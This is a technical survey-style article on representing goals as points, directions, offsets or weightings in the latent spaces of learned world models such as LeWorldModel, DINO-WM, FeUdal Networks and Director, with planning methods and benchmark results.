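# Goals as vectors in the latent space of learned world models

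## World models, latent states and planning

A world model is a learned system that predicts how a situation will change, usually given an action. Control engineers have used predictive models to choose actions since the 1960s and 1970s, but they mostly wrote the equations or the simulator by hand. A world model replaces these with a neural network trained on recordings. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a shared software platform for this research, describes most such systems as having two components. An encoder turns an observation, such as a camera image, into a list of numbers called the latent state, or latent. A predictor computes the next latent state from the current one and an action.

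A vector is a list of numbers, and it can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. If a world model represents every situation as a point, then a goal might also be a point, or it might be a direction to move in, a fixed change to add to the present state, or a set of weights on the numbers. Whether any of these works depends on what the numbers encode after training and how a planner uses them.

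### From an image to 192 numbers

*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, March 2026) presents a world model of the same name that is small enough to follow from end to end and trains on a single graphics card in a few hours.

Its encoder is a Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into small square patches and combines information across them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers, and the encoder returns 192. Nobody assigns those 192 numbers a meaning in advance. Write o for the observation and z for the latent state at time t:

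zₜ = enc(oₜ)

The predictor is a second transformer, about twice the size of the encoder. It takes the latent state and an action a, and returns its estimate of the next latent state. The hat marks a prediction:

ẑₜ₊₁ = pred(zₜ, aₜ)

In practice, the predictor in the formula can take a few earlier latents as well as the current one, and each of its steps covers a block of five actions. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt LeWorldModel independently and at first gave the predictor only one action from each block. The action it received was wrong by roughly twice the movement it had to explain, and training stalled. After Singh corrected this and three other departures from undocumented conventions, the prediction loss was 36 times lower.

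The predictor outputs only the next vector, not the next image. This design is called a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Other world models generate pixels. A JEPA can discard whatever does not help it predict, which saves much computation but leaves some of the scene out of the latent state.

### Training and the danger of collapse

LeWorldModel learns from recorded sequences of images and actions, with no scores attached and no task in view. For each recorded step, training compares the predicted latent with the encoding of the image that actually came next, and penalises the squared distance between them:

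prediction loss = ‖ẑₜ₊₁ − zₜ₊₁‖²

Used alone, this loss allows a useless solution called collapse, in which the encoder maps every image to the same vector and the predictor returns that vector whatever the action. The error is then zero. Because the encoder produces both the input to the prediction and its target, training can reduce the error by making the target trivial as easily as by improving the prediction. In a collapsed model, every plan appears to end exactly at the goal, so a planner has no basis for choosing between plans.

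Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, name the two usual kinds of remedy: adding a loss term that forces the latents to spread out, and changing the training procedure, for instance by stopping the error signal from altering the target. Some systems avoid the problem by using an encoder that others have already trained and keeping it frozen.

LeWorldModel takes the first route. Its second loss term, a regulariser with the name SIGReg, pushes the latents towards a standard Gaussian distribution: a round cloud centred on zero, with the same spread in every direction. Testing directly whether a cloud in 192 dimensions is Gaussian is hard, so SIGReg works with shadows. It draws 1,024 random directions, projects the latents onto each, and measures how far each resulting set of single numbers h departs from the ordinary bell curve. A theorem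 of Cramér and Wold justifies the shortcut, since the one-dimensional projections of a distribution, taken in all directions, determine the whole of it. The measure for one direction is the Epps–Pulley statistic,

T = ∫ w(t) |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² dt

where φ(t) is the average of e^(ith) over the projected values and w is a weighting function. The second term inside the bars, e^(−t²/2), is what φ would be for a perfect bell curve.

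Collapse always incurs this penalty. If all latents sit at one point, φ(t) has absolute value 1 for every t, while the bell curve has fallen to about 0.14 by t = 2. This gap remains wherever the point lies, and only spreading the latents out can close it.

The complete objective is the prediction loss plus λ times the average of T over the random directions. Maes and colleagues set λ to 0.1 in the paper and 0.09 in the released code. On a block-pushing task, planning deteriorated sharply at λ = 0.5, where the regulariser outweighed prediction. An earlier system by some of the same researchers needed seven loss terms and six weights like λ for the same purpose.

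The remedy seems to work. Singh saw no collapse in any of four training runs, including runs whose predictor never settled. This evidence is limited to one environment and one random seed per configuration, but Singh has no stake in the method.

### TwoRoom

Much of the evidence about latent goals comes from a very simple environment, TwoRoom. It is a square arena, seen from above, with a wall down the middle that has one door. A dot starts in one room and has to reach a target position in the other. Each action is a pair of numbers that moves the dot, and the same action from the same place always has the same effect. *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the environment with 64-by-64-pixel images. LeWorldModel uses a larger version, in which an attempt succeeds if the dot comes within 16 pixels of its target.

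The training recordings consist of 10,000 episodes averaging 92 steps. In each one, a crude, noisy rule steers the agent straight toward the door and then straight toward the target. Singh found that only about four in ten episodes reach the target before time runs out. This matters little for training a world model, which has to learn what actions do, because failed attempts show this as well as successful ones.

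An experimenter usually sets a test by picking a recorded episode, taking one image as the start and the image 25 steps later as the goal, and allowing 50 steps to get there. The goal is reachable because it comes from the same recording as the start.

TwoRoom is attractive to researchers because the dot's position, given by two numbers, determines everything that changes in the image. An experimenter can place the dot anywhere, encode the image and compare the latent with the true shortest path to the goal. Two positions on opposite sides of the wall can be a few pixels apart but far apart by the shortest path. Maes and colleagues suspect that their system plans comparatively poorly in TwoRoom because the regulariser pushes the latents to fill 192 dimensions, while the world has only two degrees of freedom.

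### One planning cycle

A trained world model needs a planner to act. LeWorldModel uses the cross-entropy method, a form of search by repeated guessing. The planner receives two images, the present view and the goal. The encoder turns the goal image into a vector z_g, the goal latent. One cycle runs as follows, with the settings from *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026), a study of LeWorldModel.

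1. The planner samples 300 random plans from a Gaussian distribution. Each plan is 25 actions long, in five blocks of five.
2. The predictor rolls each plan out in latent space. It starts from the encoding of the present view, applies the first block of actions, feeds its own output back in with the second block, and so on. After five steps there is a predicted final latent, ẑ_H, for every plan.
3. The planner scores each plan by the squared distance between its end and the goal latent, ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖². This number is the terminal cost, and lower is better.
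4. It keeps the 30 cheapest plans, computes their mean and variance, and makes those the new mean and variance of the sampling distribution. The next 300 guesses therefore cluster around what looked good in the last round.
5. After 30 rounds it takes the mean of the final 30 plans and executes all 25 actions in the real environment.
6. It encodes the view that results and begins again.

A cycle thus requires predicting 45,000 latents to evaluate 9,000 imagined plans. Short vectors make these predictions faster. Maes and colleagues report that a complete planning run takes under a second, up to 48 times faster than a comparable system that represents each image with about 200 times as many pieces. Their paper gives 10 rounds for TwoRoom, while the released code runs 30, but the difference appears harmless because Singh measured the same number of successes with both.

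The system replans because prediction errors accumulate. Each predicted latent is slightly off, and the next prediction starts from it, so the predicted endpoint becomes less reliable the further ahead the planner looks. Starting again from a new image removes the accumulated error. But with a budget of 50 steps and 25 steps per plan, the system can plan only twice.

The method is also not guaranteed to find the best plan, because it can settle on a cluster of plans that are better than their neighbours and miss a better one elsewhere. The terminal cost is the planner's only source of information about the door, the wall and progress. The planner uses only the order in which this cost ranks the 300 candidates, so bad scaling does no harm if the order is right. But a cost that ranks a dead end above a step towards the door will send the dot into the dead end.

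### Why use a latent vector as a goal

The usual alternative is to define a reward function, a formula that scores each situation, and train a policy (a network that maps situations to actions) to collect as much reward as possible. Someone has to write the formula or label the data. If the task changes, the formula changes too, and the policy ordinarily has to be retrained.

A goal latent spares the user most of the work of writing a reward function. The user supplies a picture of the desired outcome, and the encoder converts it into a latent. Comparing raw images would also avoid the need for a reward function, but, as You and colleagues note, differences between pixels mostly reflect whatever is large in the picture, such as the robot's own arm. A distance between latents might reflect the small object that the arm should move.

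The same trained model then works for any number of goals. The user replaces z_g to change the destination, or the cost to change the kind of task. Sobal and colleagues reversed the sign of the cost in their own planner, and without any retraining the agent avoided the specified state instead of approaching it. They also compared the planner with five kinds of trained policy on 23 datasets. The planner was the only method that stayed competitive in every setting, and the only one that coped with maze layouts absent from the training data. The case for latent goals rests more on this flexibility than on peak performance. Given plentiful good recordings of the two-room task, the planner succeeded about 80% of the time, against 100% for the best of the trained policies.

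### Given goals and internal goals

In all of this work, the goal comes from outside the model. A person chooses an image, the latent of that image is an input, and the encoder and predictor stay the same when someone swaps in a different goal. The location of the goal is therefore clear, but it remains open whether getting close to that vector achieves what the person wanted.

In their platform paper, Maes and colleagues contrast planning at the moment of action with reinforcement learning, which optimises a policy over many trajectories beforehand. Some policies still take a goal as input, but a policy trained on one fixed reward does not. It behaves as though it were pursuing a goal, and whatever accounts for that behaviour lies in its weights and activations. This internal goal may or may not take the form of a vector. Since nobody designed one into the network, a researcher who thinks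 there is one has to find it and then show that the network uses it to choose actions.

Two tools recur in that work. The first is the linear probe, a linear formula, w·z + b, that a researcher fits to read a known quantity from latent states. Maes and colleagues report that in TwoRoom, a probe's estimates of the dot's position have a correlation of 0.996 with the true position. A successful probe shows that the latent states contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the predictor or anything else uses it.

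A steering vector is a fixed vector that a researcher adds to a network's activations (the intermediate numbers between its input and its output) to change its behaviour. One common way to compute it is to average the activations on each of two contrasting sets of inputs and subtract one average from the other. If steering reliably changes behaviour, that is evidence that the network responds to the vector's direction. A probe alone cannot provide this evidence because it does not intervene in the computation.

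## A goal as a point in latent space

The simplest kind of latent goal is a single point, as in the planning cycle described above. With o_g for the goal image, the scheme is:

z_g = enc(o_g)

a* = arg min ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖²

Here a* is the best action sequence and H is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. In LeWorldModel this terminal cost is a sum of 192 squared differences, one for each number in the latent. Every number has a target value and counts equally, so the user cannot mark some of them as unimportant.

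The scheme delivers what the user wants under three conditions. Someone must be able to produce an image of the goal. The user must want, or at least not mind, everything the image shows. And points closer to z_g in latent space must correspond to situations closer to the goal in the world, which depends on the geometry of that space.

### From pixels to latents

Some earlier visual planners predicted whole images and compared them with the goal pixel by pixel. From about 2018, researchers began to learn the space used for the comparison. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) names three early systems. Universal Planning Networks (2018) learned representations for planning towards goals, RIG (2018) learned visual goals for reinforcement learning, and LEAP (2019) planned through a series of latent subgoals.

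Current systems differ mainly in where the encoder comes from. DINO-WM (Zhou et al., 2025) uses a frozen encoder that others had trained on well over 100 million images, and trains only the predictor. V-JEPA 2-AC (Assran et al., 2025) adds an action-conditioned predictor to a video encoder, and has controlled real robot arms. LeWorldModel trains its encoder and predictor together from scratch. All three choose actions by comparing a predicted latent with the encoding of a goal image.

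### Success on nearby goals

Maes and colleagues tested LeWorldModel and DINO-WM on TwoRoom and three other simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to match a target configuration. In Push-T, a dot has to push a T-shaped block into a target position and angle. In the cube task, a robot arm has to move a cube to a target location.

Oberweger, Schwingshackl and Murschitz (2026) repeated these tests in *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, using the released LeWorldModel and a DINO-WM they retrained. They ran ten sets of 50 episodes, where Maes and colleagues had run one set, and also measured how often random actions succeed.

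| Success rate | TwoRoom | Reacher | Push-T | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 25% | 11% | 2% | 46% |
| LeWorldModel, published | 87% | 86% | 96% | 74% |
| LeWorldModel, repeat | 86% | 82% | 86% | 70% |
| DINO-WM, published | 100% | 79% | 74% | 86% |
| DINO-WM, repeat | 100% | 77% | 76% | 79% |

Push-T gives the clearest evidence that the scheme works. Random actions almost never solve it, while LeWorldModel succeeds in most episodes even at the lower of the two figures. The cube results are weaker evidence, because random actions succeed nearly half the time. Presumably the cube's start and goal positions are almost the same in many of those episodes.

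The goals in the repeat tests lie only 25 steps ahead. The two papers disagree about the original TwoRoom test. Maes and colleagues say its goals were also 25 steps ahead, but Oberweger and colleagues report that the published figure came from goals 100 steps ahead with a budget of 150. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) criticize earlier tests in this field for often including goals that were nearly met at the start.

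So the success rates mostly reflect short trips. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) found the same pattern with a different frozen encoder in a similar two-room world. Their planner reached 21 of 25 goals in the room where it started, but only 6 of 25 in the other.

### Obtaining the goal image

In these benchmarks, the goal image comes from a recording in which the goal was already reached. A user with a new task has no such recording. *Grounded World Model* (Li, Feng et al., 2026) points out that someone has to photograph the desired end state in the actual scene before the robot can act. To have a robot clear a table, for example, a user would first have to clear it and photograph the result. Tasks with several stages need several photographs. To pick up an object and put it down elsewhere, V-JEPA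 2-AC needs two intermediate images as well as the final one, and it switches between them on a fixed schedule.

An image generator can sometimes supply the goal image. SuSIE, for example, edits the robot's current view into an image of the next subgoal. But a generator has to fill in the whole scene, including parts the user hasn't described. Oberweger and colleagues decided against rendering an artificial goal observation for their planner because the renderer would have to invent a pose for the arm, and the arm might be unable to reach it.

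A still image cannot represent some goals. It does not show how fast an arm is moving, so it cannot specify a target speed. It also cannot specify conditions on how the goal is reached, such as carrying a cup without spilling.

### What else the photograph specifies

Suppose a user wants a cube on the left side of a table and supplies a photograph of it there. The photograph also specifies the cube's exact position, the pose of the robot's arm, the position of every other object and the lighting. Many situations would satisfy the user, but the photograph shows only one. The terminal cost then penalises all the others according to their distance from it.

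The arm's pose can lead the planner to choose the wrong plan, because the planner controls the arm. Suppose one plan puts the cube in its goal position but leaves the arm in a new pose, which adds 9 to the cost, and another matches the arm's pose but leaves the cube on the right, which adds 4. The planner will choose the second plan. These numbers are invented, but the formula allows such a case. The arm often fills more of the picture than the cube, and LeWorldModel's training gives the encoder no information about which of the two matters to the user.

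A difference in lighting between the goal image and the current scene doesn't affect the ranking of plans if no action can change the light and the encoder stores lighting in separate latent dimensions. The difference then adds the same amount to every plan's score. But if the encoder mixes lighting with position, a darker room can shift the latent in the same way as a moved object, which can change the ranking.

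There is reason to expect some mixing in practice. *RoboCat* (2023), which describes a robot policy that took goal images, names lighting and the positions of irrelevant objects as a known difficulty with such goals. General-purpose visual encoders preserve this kind of detail by design. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (Fu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) notes that these encoders record textures, lighting and background that have no bearing on control, such as the colour of the walls when a robot is crossing a room.

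The standard benchmarks barely test any of this. The start and goal images come from the same recording, so the lighting and background already match. In the cube task, an episode succeeds if the cube ends within 4 centimetres of its target, wherever the arm is. But the demonstrator used the arm pose shown in the goal image with the cube in that position, so copying the pose does little harm and may help. *EpicWorldModel* (2026) raises the more general concern that a goal image may give the planner information that nobody would have in real use.

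### Goals given as coordinates

A robot engineer would normally specify the cube's target as three coordinates and leave everything else unspecified. Oberweger and colleagues developed a way to do this without changing the planner. Their world models take input from a simulated laser scanner that returns 10,000 points in space, though the method does not depend on the scanner and should also work with images. One model, Point-LeWM, adapts LeWorldModel to these scans and plans about as well as the original. The other, Point-Delta-JEPA, avoids collapse in a different way, by requiring a small network to recover the robot's actions from the change in the latent during training.

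With the encoder frozen, they trained a further network m that takes target coordinates c and the current latent, and returns a goal latent. The training examples are pairs of moments from one recording, k steps apart, with k between 5 and 25. The network receives the earlier latent and the later coordinates, and has to produce the later latent:

loss = ‖m(cₜ₊ₖ, zₜ) − zₜ₊ₖ‖²

At test time the user supplies coordinates, and the output of m takes the place of the encoded goal observation.

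The network needs the current latent because the coordinates of a cube do not determine a whole scene. Many latents are compatible with them, one for each pose of the arm and each arrangement of the background. Let μ be the average of these compatible latents. For any output m, the expected loss splits into two parts:

average of ‖m − z‖² = ‖m − μ‖² + average of ‖z − μ‖²

Only the first part depends on m, and it is smallest when m equals μ, so a network trained this way learns to return the average.

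A goal latent computed as an average may not correspond to any real scene. The latents of real observations lie near a curved surface, called the latent manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The average of points on a curved surface usually lies off that surface. For example, two opposite points on a circle average to its centre. If the cube is in the same place in every recording, but the arm is on the left in half of them and on the right in the other half, the goal latent falls midway between the two groups, and perhaps no arrangement of the arm produces it.

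The same equation also suggests why this need not ruin a plan. If m is replaced with the predicted endpoint ẑ_H, ranking plans by distance to μ is the same as ranking them by their average squared distance to all the compatible latents. The best-ranked plan is therefore a compromise between them, which mainly affects the arm because all of these latents have the cube in the right place.

Giving the network the current latent narrows the range, because the background is then known. The only things that still vary are those that can move within 25 steps and that the coordinates don't specify. The current latent should therefore matter for the cube task, where the arm is free, and make little difference in the other three, where the coordinates specify everything that moves.

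The results largely agree. On Push-T, Point-LeWM succeeded 85.0% of the time with a goal latent computed from coordinates alone and 84.8% with an encoded scan of the goal. TwoRoom and Reacher also showed no clear loss. On the cube task, Point-Delta-JEPA succeeded 84.2% of the time with a goal scan, 72.0% with coordinates alone, and 82.4% with coordinates and the current latent. Point-LeWM stayed at about 65% under all three conditions, so the loss from averaging appeared in only one of the two models. But 65% is not far above the 46% for random actions, so a small loss in Point-LeWM would be hard to see.

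The coordinate network also worked for cube goals above the table, although every cube goal in the recordings was on it. Oberweger and colleagues tested target positions up to 32 centimetres above the table, with the cube already in the gripper at the start. In 795 trials, the cube came within a median of 0.68 centimetres of the target, compared with 0.67 centimetres when the planner received a simulated scan of the exact goal state. The demonstrator had presumably carried cubes through the air while moving them, so the network had probably been trained on similar scenes, though never as the end of a task.

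Coordinates work better than a scan as the goal when the sensor is poor, because they contain no sensor noise. When half the laser returns were missing from both the current view and the goal scan, Point-LeWM kept 27% of its normal success rate on Push-T. It kept about 50% when the goal was given as coordinates.

This approach requires the positions of the relevant objects to be labelled throughout the training recordings, which goal images avoid. The planning tests also ran only in simulation, with an idealised sensor.

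### Goals given in words

A sentence such as "put the cube on the left" leaves even more of the scene unspecified than coordinates do. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (October 2026) trained a small network to turn the current view and a sentence into a goal latent. Their test scenes contain several small objects and two coloured zones, so the sentence has to specify which ones are meant. They first had to retrain LeWorldModel with an extra loss, because its encoder had dropped the small objects from the latent.

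When the task was only to move to a named zone, the planner succeeded 84% of the time with the goal given as a sentence and 100% with a goal image. The network did respond to the words, since the planner ended closer to the named zone in all 300 episodes when the experimenters swapped the two zones, putting the wrong colour where the target usually was.

Pushing an object to a zone went much worse. At two levels of difficulty, planning succeeded 6% and 4% of the time with a single sentence as the goal, against 30% and 17% with a goal image. To find out why, Strohm and colleagues trained a similar network on goal images instead of sentences, and it performed as well as ordinary goal-image planning. So the drop in success comes from converting the sentence to a latent. They attribute the drop to the network having to return a single latent for a sentence that describes a set of acceptable states.

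Splitting the instruction into three stages, with a sentence for each, raised success to 25% on both levels. The planner had to get behind the object, then push it halfway, then bring it to the zone. Images of the same stages gave success rates of 62% and 55%. Using unfamiliar nouns in the sentences reduced success to 9% and 6%.

Barbeau and colleagues built the stages into the world model itself. The predictor in their system, LAGO, has two jobs. Given an action, it predicts the next latent. Given a sentence and a number between 0 and 1, it predicts the latent of the scene when that fraction of the remaining task is complete. It learned the second job from 10,000 demonstrations with written instructions. To plan, LAGO generates five subgoals z₁ to z₅, spaced evenly from the present to the end of the task, and scores a plan by how close its path comes to each of them:

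J = Σₖ λᵏ · softminₕ d(ẑₕ, zₖ)

Here d is the mean squared difference between two latents, and the soft minimum over the steps h approximates the path's closest approach to each subgoal. The factor λ ≤ 1 can give later subgoals less weight. The path may pass the subgoals at any time, and LAGO generates new ones each time it replans.

LAGO reached every TwoRoom goal at every distance tested, including distances at which LeWorldModel, with a goal image, reached none. Most of this success seems to come from the subgoals. LAGO failed with only one subgoal, and planners that were given correct subgoals, without using language, also scored 100%. LAGO was less successful at moving a cube over long distances. At the longest distance, it succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 40% for a policy that imitated the demonstrations directly.

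Li and colleagues avoid the step from sentence to scene latent altogether. They start from a frozen model that others had trained to match videos with written descriptions, and train a predictor to work inside it. For each candidate plan, the predictor produces the latent of the video that would follow. The frozen model then converts that latent and the instruction into two vectors of length 1, u and v, and the planner picks the plan with the highest cosine similarity between them. For vectors of length 1,

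‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2 cos(u, v)

so the highest cosine is also the smallest distance. The goal is still a point, but it lies in a space where closeness means that a description fits a video. Many different arm poses can fit the same description, which should reduce the over-specification that comes with a photograph.

On 288 simulated tasks with unfamiliar pictures and instructions, this planner succeeded 87% of the time. Ten robot policies trained on the same demonstrations averaged 22%. The planner only had to choose among 12 recorded motions, so the test measures how well it matched motions to instructions, not how well it could generate them. In a second simulation, it completed all 70 trials. V-JEPA 2-AC, which chose from the same candidate motions using a goal photograph, completed 25. On a real robot arm, the planner completed 55 of 60 pick-and-place steps, while separate software proposed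 the motions.

Precise contact was harder. When the planner had to find its own pushing motion, it moved the named cube at least 3 centimetres in 153 of 300 attempts, though it never moved the wrong cube. The method also depends heavily on the video-language model. When Li and colleagues replaced the predictions with the true future videos, the model they had chosen solved 93% of the 288 tasks, but a smaller version solved 33%.

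## A goal as a direction, an offset or a weighting

A goal latent gives a target value for every number in the latent state. Often a user only wants to move the cube further left, turn the joint by 90 degrees, or keep the speed high and ignore everything else. A vector can instead express such goals as a direction, an offset or a weighting, each with its own assumption about the latent space.

A direction is a vector g of length 1. A plan scores well if it moves the latent state along g, wherever it starts:

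score = cos(ẑ_H − zₜ, g)

The cosine is 1 when the movement lines up with g, 0 when it is at right angles to g, and −1 when it points the opposite way. Treating a direction as a goal assumes that moving the same way through latent space means the same kind of change in the world.

An offset v has a length as well as a direction. The planner adds it to the current latent, z_g = zₜ + v, and treats the result as an ordinary goal latent. For this to work, the size of the change, as well as its direction, has to carry over from one situation to another, and zₜ + v has to lie close to the latent of some real situation.

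A weighting w assigns one number to each feature of a situation. The features φ may be the latent numbers themselves or quantities computed from them, and the reward is their weighted sum:

r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + … + w_dφ_d

Expressing a goal as a weighting assumes that a weighted sum of the available features captures what the user cares about. A weight of zero makes a feature irrelevant.

If the features are the components of the final latent, a weighting is almost the same as a direction. The reward w·ẑ_H equals w·zₜ + w·(ẑ_H − zₜ), and the first term is the same for every plan, so the planner ranks plans by how far they move along w. The cosine between ẑ_H − zₜ and w does not depend on how far a plan moves, but it penalises sideways movement. Neither score sets a stopping point, so a strong planner may move the latent well past what the user intended.

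### Directions in FeUdal Networks

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, used directions as goals in an agent for Atari games and 3D mazes. The agent consists of two networks. The Manager computes a latent state sₜ from the screen and outputs a goal vector gₜ of length 1. The Worker chooses the actual game moves, taking the sum of the most recent goal vectors as one of its inputs. It earns a bonus for moving the latent state in the directions the Manager set:

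bonusₜ = (1/c) Σᵢ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), for i = 1 to c

With c = 10, the formula compares each of the last ten goal vectors with the change in the latent state since that goal was set.

The Manager learns from the game's score. Training turns gₜ towards the direction in which the latent state moved over the next ten steps if the score was better than expected, and away from it if the score was worse. The goal therefore comes to represent how the latent state moves when the agent scores well. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose not to train gₜ through the Worker's errors because they expected that this would leave it as an internal signal with no meaning of its own. The agent is not strictly a world model because it has no predictor, but its goals lie in a learned latent space.

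"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" gives two reasons for preferring directions to points. The Worker, the module that chooses actions, can more reliably shift the latent state in some direction than take it to an arbitrary new location. A direction is also reusable, because the same vector can stand for evading an enemy or swimming up for air across a large part of the latent space. In tests on the submarine game Seaquest, a goal vector from a recorded game was held fixed for a whole episode. Depending on the vector, the submarine kept to a particular area or repeated a manoeuvre, and one vector made it swim up for air.

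To test the choice, they trained a version with absolute goals, adjusted the Worker's bonus to match and changed nothing else. This version learned to play but scored significantly lower. The result suggests that directions work better in this agent, though it doesn't fully isolate their effect, since the Worker also received the game's own reward. The agent with directional goals had mixed results against an ordinary recurrent network. On Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, it solved the first room in under 200 training epochs, while the recurrent network needed more than 300. The recurrent network did better on Breakout, Seaquest and Alien.

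### Director's goal codes

In *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels*, Hafner, Lee and colleagues (2022) kept the division into manager and worker but went back to representing goals as points in latent space. Their agent, Director, has a full world model with latents of 1,024 numbers. Every eight steps, the manager picks a new goal latent, and the worker earns reward for getting close to it.

The manager chooses each goal as a short code, which a separate network expands into a goal latent for the worker. A code consists of eight choices with eight options each, which allows 8⁸, or about 17 million, combinations. Hafner and colleagues trained the network to compress latents from situations the agent had visited into codes and expand them again, so its outputs should stay near the latent manifold. If the manager output the 1,024 numbers of a latent directly, it would have to find useful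 vectors by trial and error in an enormous space, where most vectors presumably match no real situation.

Coding each goal as eight separate choices lets similar goals share most of their code. A single long list of goals would be simpler, but it would need roughly one entry for each distinct situation, and nothing learned about one entry would transfer to another.

Hafner and colleagues also tried the obvious design, which worked surprisingly well in some environments but failed where rewards were sparser. The full system learned to walk a four-legged robot through four mazes using a first-person camera and sensor readings from the robot's body, with no map or readings of its location. A version of the same agent without a manager succeeded only in the smallest maze. The world model can also turn goal latents back into images, so people can see which goals the manager picked. In Pong, it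 picked screens with a higher score on the scoreboard.

### Why an offset can turn a joint the wrong way

The natural way to obtain an offset is to encode a situation before and after the desired change, then subtract the first encoding from the second. Researchers compute many steering vectors in a similar way. Whether the offset represents the same change in other situations depends on the shape of the encoding, as the example of a single robot joint shows.

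Suppose the latent represents the joint's angle θ by two numbers, (cos θ, sin θ). This suits a joint that can turn all the way round, since 359 degrees and 1 degree get nearly the same latent. The latent is (1, 0) at 0 degrees and (0, 1) at 90 degrees, so the offset for "turn by +90 degrees" is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1).

Adding that offset at 180 degrees, where the latent is (−1, 0), gives (−2, 1). No angle has this latent, because every valid latent lies on a circle of radius 1. A planner that minimises distance will choose the nearest point on the circle, at about 153 degrees, and so turn the joint 27 degrees the wrong way.

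| Starting angle | Latent plus offset | Nearest valid angle | Resulting turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (0, 1) | 90° | +90° |
| 90° | (−1, 2) | 117° | +27° |
| 135° | (−1.71, 1.71) | 135° | none |
| 180° | (−2, 1) | 153° | −27° |
| 270° | (−1, 0) | 180° | −90° |

The offset (−1, 1) points towards 135 degrees on the circle, so it pulls the joint towards that angle from either side. It therefore acts more like a target angle than an instruction to turn. A similar effect may explain why a fixed direction kept the Seaquest submarine in one area.

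The latent contains everything needed to turn the joint correctly. A quarter turn takes (x, y) to (−y, x) at every angle. But this is a rotation, which multiplies the latent by a matrix, and adding a fixed vector cannot reproduce it.

### The affine condition

The general rule follows from asking when an offset works everywhere. Let f be the factor to change, such as an angle or a position, and let u be everything else in the scene. An offset v(δ) stands for a change of size δ in every situation if

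enc(f + δ, u) − enc(f, u) = v(δ) for all f and u

Making two changes in a row must give the same result as making their sum at once, so v(δ₁ + δ₂) = v(δ₁) + v(δ₂). The only continuous functions with this property have the form v(δ) = δa, where a is a fixed vector. Starting from f = 0, this gives

enc(f, u) = f·a + b(u)

A given offset changes the factor f by the same amount at every point in the latent space only if the encoding is affine in f, meaning that each extra unit of f adds the same vector a.

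The condition can fail because the latent follows a curve as f changes, as it does for the joint, or because the vector a depends on the rest of the scene. For example, if a latent stores the position of a robot's hand, straightening the elbow moves the latent in a direction that depends on the shoulder's angle, so an offset computed with the arm raised will be wrong with the arm lowered.

Offsets are more accurate for small changes, because a short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. An offset for +10 degrees, computed at 0 degrees and added at 20, turns the joint by about 9 degrees. Offsets can therefore work well near the situation where they were computed but fail further away.

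A successful linear probe doesn't show that the same offset will work from every starting point. Suppose a latent stores an object's position x as (x, x²). A probe can read x perfectly from the first number. The offset that moves the object from x = 0 to x = 1 is (1, 1). Adding it at x = 2 gives (3, 5), and the nearest valid latent has x of about 2.27. The object moves in the right direction but covers only about a quarter of the intended distance.

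Some systems use goals that look like offsets but are points. In *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott (2024) gave their lower-level agent the difference between the goal latent and the current latent, citing earlier findings that such relative goals generalise better. They still rewarded the agent for closeness to the goal latent itself, so the goal remained a point and the affine condition didn't apply.

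### Straight lines through TwoRoom

A planner can also use the offset between the present latent and the goal latent as a route. Dividing the offset into equal steps gives a straight line of intermediate latents to follow. Nguyen, Xu and Huang tested this with a frozen LeWorldModel in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (May 2026).

They trained a small network to predict the action that leads from one latent to the next. On pairs of consecutive latents from real recordings in TwoRoom, its R² was 0.993, so it accounted for 99.3% of the variation in the actions. They then drew a straight line from the start latent to the goal latent and used the network to predict an action for each step along it.

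This reached the goal in 18% of attempts. Adding noise to the network's training inputs raised the figure to 34%, not far above the 25% that Oberweger and colleagues measured for random actions in TwoRoom. Using the predictor to correct the line three times gave 42%, and choosing the best of ten noisy candidates gave 48%. LeWorldModel's usual search succeeded in 87% of attempts.

Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the wall, since a successful path has to curve through the doorway and the straight line doesn't. The effect of the noise suggests another cause. The R² of 0.993 applied only to real latents, and points halfway between two of them can lie off the latent manifold, where the network had no training examples. The noise made the network more tolerant of unfamiliar inputs.

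The same team then replaced the straight line with a different network, which takes the current latent, the whole goal latent and the number of steps left, and outputs the next action. It succeeded in every TwoRoom episode, and it matched or beat the search in seven of eight comparisons across four tasks. The team had trained it on pairs of latents up to 50 steps apart in the recordings, where the agent always heads for the door first. When they trained it only on pairs one step apart, success in TwoRoom fell to 34%. The current and goal latents together were enough to choose good actions, but the network had to learn the route from examples.

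### Weights on a distance

The simplest weighting keeps the goal latent and changes how much each number counts:

cost = Σᵢ mᵢ (ẑ_H,ᵢ − z_g,ᵢ)²

Setting mᵢ to 0 removes the i-th number from the goal. Director provides indirect evidence that being able to leave numbers out helps. Its worker did substantially worse when its reward was the negative distance to the goal latent than when it was based on the inner product Σ gᵢsᵢ. Hafner and colleagues suspect this is because a zero in the goal removes that number from the inner product, while the distance still depends on sᵢ². They list such masks as a possible improvement.

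*Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) describes a system with an explicit mask. People compared pairs of images and answered simple questions, such as which one shows the door open wider. An encoder trained on their answers for a few hundred images gives each labelled factor its own latent number. The user selects the factors that matter, and the mask excludes the rest from the distance calculation. In tasks where a robot had to push one object among several, the masked distance tracked the object's real distance from its target better than latent distance in an ordinary image encoder.

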